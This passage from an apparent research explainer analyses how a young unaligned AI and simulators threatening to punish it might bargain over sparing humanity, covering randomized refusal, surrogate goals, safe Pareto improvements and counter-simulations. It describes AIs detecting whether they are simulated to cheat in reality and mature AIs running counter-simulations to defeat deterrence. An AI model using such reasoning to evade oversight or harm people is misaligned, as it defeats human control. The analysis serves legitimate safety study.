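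If the AI takes the simulators' behaviour as given, refusing only some of the time is never its best policy. When it thinks there is a 10% chance that they are bound, it loses 0.5 by always refusing and 0.55 by yielding one time in ten. At 30%, it loses 1.45 by yielding one time in ten, but only 1 by always yielding. Refusing at random can therefore only work by deterring simulators who predict it and see that binding themselves would gain them nothing. Refusing every time would deter them just as well, but the people in the AI's world have a reason to prefer the random version, because it spares them almost one time in ten.

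The method is more useful if both sides adopt it. Simulators can make refusal unprofitable by punishing slightly more than one refusing AI in five. The AI then loses about 1 on average whether it refuses or yields, and the simulators lose only about 0.2 on each AI that refuses. Because the simulators now lose less by punishing this way, the AI must yield even less often to keep their threat unprofitable, at most about one time in 46. If both sides get these rates right, the AI ends up with about −1 and the simulators with about 0, instead of −5 and −1.

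That is a big improvement, and the two sides can achieve it without communicating, but each has to know the other's payoffs fairly accurately. A young AI can only guess how much a distant civilization values a planet full of strangers. If it guesses too low, it will yield too often and make threats profitable. An AI with no idea of the simulators' payoffs would have to refuse every time to be sure of keeping threats unprofitable.

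### Graded commitments

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that both sides will commit without looking, and tries to keep the damage in proportion to the conflict between their demands. Two parties each commit to taking a certain share of a pie. If both choose 49%, there is no conflict. If both choose 51%, each follows two rules:

- Destroy whatever the other side takes above 49%.
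- For each percentage point by which your own share falls short of 51%, destroy another half a point of the other side's share.

The first rule leaves each side with 49%. Both are two points short, so each destroys one more point, leaving both with 48%. They are then three points short, which takes them to 47.5%, and the shares settle at 47%. Together they lose 6% of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2%.

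The second rule is meant to discourage gambling. With only the first rule, a party could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who wanted just 30%, and would still get 49% if it met someone who wanted 51%. With both rules, the party that demands 70% gets 28% against the opponent who wants 51%, and the opponent gets 9%. If that party had also demanded 51%, it would have got 47%.

Larger overlaps are much more destructive. If both sides demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, neither gets anything. The scheme therefore depends on each side guessing the other's demand quite well, which the proposal's author expected superintelligences to do.

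The author found the flaw described earlier, that a harmless-looking exception can reward blind commitment, and withdrew the claim that commitment races are easy to avoid. The author kept only the claim that graded punishment can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter suggested punishing the decision to become stubborn. Suppose greedy bargainers keep turning themselves into rocks with ultimatums written on them, because nobody would bother to punish a rock. People will come to suspect every rock and refuse its ultimatum, to discourage other bargainers from becoming rocks. The author thought this might be right, but only if a fairly simple mind can be influenced by how a much more complex one would respond to it. Here the simpler mind is the young AI deciding whether to become stubborn, and it may not be able to predict the simulators well enough.

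Simulators could still punish an AI in proportion to how far it falls short of their demand. Suppose a young AI has committed to giving them at most 80% of what they want, perhaps by leaving everyone alive and free but taking part of the Earth for factories. The simulators have committed to insisting on 90%. With proportional punishment, the AI loses 0.5 from being punished instead of 5. It also loses 0.8 by giving the simulators most of what they want, and they get about 7.

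Grading works here because the two commitments nearly match. But if the AI has committed to ignoring simulators completely, the shortfall is 100% and the punishment is as severe as before. The AI also can't use the pie rules itself, because it can't destroy anything that belongs to the simulators.

### Commitments that can be withdrawn

A promise by each side to back down if the other has also committed may not prevent the standoff, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add an escape clause, but may leave it out for fear that the other would exploit it by making a high demand. In the deterrence game, simulators who punish refusal unless the AI has committed to it are responsive simulators, the kind a refusing AI hopes to face.

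A protocol called Boomerang tries to solve this by settling in advance who has to back down. In the game of Chicken, it works as if a steering wheel thrown out of the window came back a minute later, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. It has three main rules:

1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, during which its maker can decide to withdraw it.
2. Each party submits its final decision in encrypted form before its period ends and reveals it afterwards, so nobody can cut the period short to put pressure on the other.
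3. A party can make its decision depend on another party's only if the other's period ends first.

Suppose Alice throws out her wheel one second into the game and Bob throws out his a second later. Alice's period ends first, so Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice does not", but Alice can't make hers depend on his. She keeps her commitment, and he swerves. Another rule lets Alice accept a better deal if Bob offers one. In the protocol's example, Bob offers to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20.

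Letting the earlier commitment win requires a record of commitment dates that both parties trust, such as a blockchain or one kept by an international body. It must also be hard to make commitments outside that record. Simulators and a young AI share no such record, except perhaps what people wrote before their histories diverged. Even if they did go by dates, Nelson's 2007 promise would always take priority over a commitment by an AI built in 2040, so the AI would have no reason to take part.

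Either side could still give itself a waiting period. An AI could leave the humans alone while it reconsidered, and simulators could put off their first simulation. Waiting would help each side catch its own mistakes, but it wouldn't give either side a reason to back down. Bob withdraws because he can see that Alice committed first and has not changed her mind, whereas the AI cannot see what the simulators have done.

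### Revealing secrets conditionally

Two sides may also fail to reach a deal because they hide information from each other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers to divide it, without knowing whether the second has a strong army. If the second country is strong, it could get a better offer by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The second country therefore keeps its strength secret, the first offers too little, and they fight.

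The solution is to reveal the secret only to someone who has committed not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, the parties can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The parties must be able to see each other's commitments and share a source of random numbers, but they don't need a mediator.

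To put this into practice, they adapt Oesterheld's programs, which simulate one another and occasionally cooperate without checking. The shared random numbers make the programs do this at the same time. The programs must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in the real game. Nelson's plan depends on the same kind of ignorance.

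A young AI might want to hide what it fears most from its simulators, but it can't keep secrets from anyone who can run a copy of it. Simulators who have committed to punishing a hostile AI would want to prove that commitment, but they can't prove anything to an AI that can't inspect them. If they prove it to a copy, the copy learns that it is in a simulation, and the original still knows nothing. A method that requires transparency from both sides therefore fails, because the simulators aren't transparent to the AI. Even with full transparency, the parties would have many possible deals to choose from and could still disagree about which was fair.

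### Making conflict less destructive

Two drivers playing Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will want to toss it if each is sure the other is about to swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses this example to show why two people may be unable to agree on a better outcome even when a crash would be terrible for both.

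A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever strategies they would have used. It avoids the problem by leaving open who wins. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the drivers write their moves on paper and agree beforehand on the outcome of each pair of moves. The table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

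| Moves chosen | Ordinary game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First goes straight, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second goes straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the paper game is halfway between the original payoff and 5. This halves the differences between payoffs, so the drivers have no reason to play differently. Neither is worse off, whatever they would have done. The extra value comes from another option, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never normally choose it, but will if the first promises to share the proceeds.

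If both drivers write "straight", they crash five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, which averages −2. The arrangement needs this risk because if writing "straight" never led to a crash, both drivers would write it every time. A driver who had expected the other to swerve, and so to get 5, would then be worse off than in the ordinary game.

The argument assumes, roughly, that people play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. The argument also requires both drivers to sign up before they play, which simulators and a young AI can't do. However, one type of safe Pareto improvement can begin with a change that one side makes on its own.

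### A harmless penalty in place of the real one

An agent with a *surrogate goal* has made itself also averse to something harmless, so that others will threaten it with that instead of with something it originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this type in unpublished work in 2016, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, and Oesterheld later developed the more general theory.

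Suppose a caravan's guards announce that they will treat toy guns exactly like real ones. They will surrender to them just as often, and any guard hit by a toy dart will lie down and play dead until the robbery is over. Bandits who don't want to kill anyone can switch to toy guns and steal as much as before. If they keep using real guns, the caravan is no worse off than it was.

Nelson's rogue AI, which wants to calculate C to 400 decimal places, could do something similar. Before making any other commitments, it could give itself an aversion to simulators writing down a wrong 401st digit, as strong as its aversion to never getting its answer. When a copy harmed humans, the simulators would write down a wrong digit but let the copy finish its calculation, so the punishment would not set back its original goal.

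The simulators would also keep their influence, because an AI in base reality would fear the wrong digit as much as it used to fear a shutdown and would spare humanity just as often. DiGiovanni suggests making the harmless threat slightly easier to carry out than the real one, so that the threatener has a reason to switch to it. In the deterrence game, the AI's loss from a standoff, measured by its original goal, would fall from 5 to 0, and the simulators would lose slightly less than 1.

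This remedy suits both sides unusually well because the AI doesn't need an agreement and the simulators can see the new goal when they run a copy. It would also satisfy Matolcsi's scruples about uncooperative AIs. But in a world where the AI refuses, the humans still die, and the only difference is that the simulators treat the AI's copies more kindly.

### How a harmless penalty changes incentives

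The toy guns help only if they don't lead the guards to resist more often. Guards who know that nobody will shoot them have an obvious reason to do so, and bandits who foresee this will go back to real guns. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

A young AI would face the same temptation. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that the simulators are bound, and that this is enough to make it spare humanity and lose 1 if it has no surrogate goal. With a surrogate goal, it could refuse and lose nothing it originally cared about. But to keep the simulators interested in threatening the surrogate goal, it must spare humanity as often as it would if the penalty harmed its original goals.

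This commitment is strange because the AI has to work out what it would have done if harmless penalties had not been an option. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of the requirement. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. For example, an agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would not and that it would therefore face real conflict. This agent meets the first requirement but not the second, and DiGiovanni is unsure whether meeting the first is enough.

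An AI that truly hates the wrong digit would have less trouble, because it would no longer want to exploit the harmless penalty. But it would have to start hating the digit before deciding how often to refuse, and DiGiovanni suspects that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A young AI may already have too little time to commit itself.

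The simulators may also become more willing to punish. Some civilizations might be unwilling to shut down a conscious AI but willing to write down a wrong digit. Suppose that before the change, 10% of simulators would have punished an AI for refusing. The AI would have refused and lost 0.5 on average. If harmless penalties raise this to 30%, an AI that keeps its promise to treat them as real will give in and lose 1. The change benefits the humans in its world but leaves the AI worse off, even though each penalty hurts it less.

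Simulators could check the AI's side of the bargain by running it in two worlds, one where people had written about surrogate goals and one where nobody had, to see whether it refused more often in the first. The AI can't run the same test on the simulators.

### Agreeing on a fallback

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement, called *renegotiation*, takes effect only when bargaining fails. Each side makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands conflict and both sides have adopted this policy, they propose less destructive outcomes and accept one if their proposals match. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If they renegotiate, both try to take over without using the device. Two sides could also agree to simulate a war and abide by the result.

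*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, gives conditions under which each side would choose such a policy. With these policies, neither side ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other. To avoid encouraging tough demands, each side offers only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than giving in would have been.

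In the deterrence game, the AI gets −1 if it gives in to the simulators, and they get 0 if they give in to it. A fallback should therefore leave the AI with at least −1 and the simulators with at least 0, instead of the −5 and −1 they get when neither gives in. For example, the AI could spare humanity in one world out of ten, and the simulators could impose a penalty of 1 on copies that refused. The result is the same as when both sides randomize. Unlike the wrong digit, this fallback would also save some of the people in worlds where the AI would otherwise have killed everyone.

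These conditions are hard for the simulators and the young AI to meet. Each must be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded if its own had been different, so that neither can secretly become tougher when offered a fallback. Each must also expect that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The young AI can only guess whether either condition holds.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda focuses on keeping safe Pareto improvements available to future AIs. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it.

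Under this agenda, the group is testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, studying when agents would want to use such improvements, and preparing to hand some of the research over to AIs. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the tests might work. *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) reports that all three parts had made progress by the middle of the year, but that the group had very few people to work on them and planned a four-week course in August to train more. The theory is therefore still at an early stage, and the incentive questions that matter most for a young AI remain open.

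### Bargaining by actual strength

The two sides could also avoid a race by ignoring who committed first and basing a settlement on what each could have won in a fight. Lucius Bushnaq argued for this in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If Alice and Bob both think Alice would almost certainly win a fight over a chocolate pie, they may agree to give her nearly all of it and Bob a small piece, whose size should depend on his chance of winning. Bushnaq saw no reason why Bob should get more by promising to simulate Alice later in the worlds where Bob won.

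Suppose humanity had one chance in 1,000 of defeating the AI. The AI would then win in 999 worlds for every one in which humanity won. A paperclip maximizer that counted paperclips across all these worlds would lose 999 planets by sparing every humanity it defeated. It would spare them only if the one victorious humanity gave it at least 999 planets in total, however many simulations humanity divided them among.

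The number of simulations does matter to AIs that care about their own situation, so a victorious AI can respond by running the counter-simulations described earlier. If each victorious AI runs as many simulations of young AIs as each victorious humanity does, humans will run only one in 1,000 of them. The counter-simulations must also reward copies that refuse to spare humanity. If a young AI's behaviour made no difference to what happened to it in a counter-simulation, it could ignore that possibility and consider only base reality and the humans' simulations.

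With such rewards, counter-simulations could defeat the deterrent even if the simulators were certain to punish. In the deterrence game, a shutdown is a loss of 50 for the AI, but it counts as 5 because the AI thinks there is one chance in ten that it is in the humans' simulation. Suppose counter-simulations reduced that chance to one in 100, and copies in them gained as much by refusing as a real AI would. The shutdown would then count as only 0.5, less than the 1 the AI would lose by sparing humanity, so the AI would refuse. The simulators could respond by running more simulations, and mature AIs could do the same, so the side with more resources would eventually win.

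Matolcsi replied that the mature AI would need more resources to outbid humanity for its young copies' cooperation than to run counter-simulations. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued each planet equally would not give up several to keep one. This reply is good if the young AI wants planets, but weaker if it mainly wants to survive, because a mature AI could let its copies live using few resources.

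Bushnaq doubted that anyone would need an arms race of simulations, because an AI with a good decision theory would consider only humanity's chance of winning and what humanity offered in return. The worry was that humanity's fair share might keep it alive for only a year rather than a billion years.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed that humans shouldn't be able to trick an AI into giving up more than their position justified, but thought they needed very little. He estimated that one part in 100 million of expected resources would be enough to keep people alive. He roughly guessed that evolved life, including aliens, controls about half of all resources, and thought that even a share of one part in 1,000 would probably be enough to secure human survival. Matolcsi agreed, and said he wanted to trade away only part of the share that humanity's chance of winning entitled it to.

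Their replies are convincing unless humanity's chances of winning were extremely poor. A thousand planets would be a tiny share of what a civilization with billions of galaxies owns. Compensating the AI for delay would be harder. Matolcsi's upper estimate is that each year of delay loses one part in 100 million of the reachable universe. If humanity had one chance in 1,000 of winning, it would then have to give the AI about one part in 100,000 of everything it owned for each year of delay. If it had one chance in a billion, it would have to give ten times everything it owned for each year.

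Bargaining by strength also gives the two sides something to agree on besides who committed first. But they could disagree about humanity's chance of winning, and an AI that expected simulators to adapt to it might still hold out for everything.

Nate Soares suggested a more direct deal after discussing the scheme privately with Matolcsi. Friendly aliens in the same universe as the AI could approach it openly, instead of posing as simulators, and buy the humans from it, or a record of their minds if that is all it has kept. They and the AI could talk, inspect each other and make an ordinary contract, avoiding most of the other remedies' difficulties. The AI only has to expect a buyer and keep something to sell. Soares warned that the buyers might have their own plans for the people they bought, and expected the result to be weird more often than nice. Matolcsi still wanted to run some disguised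 simulations, because an AI might eventually discover no friendly aliens within reach.
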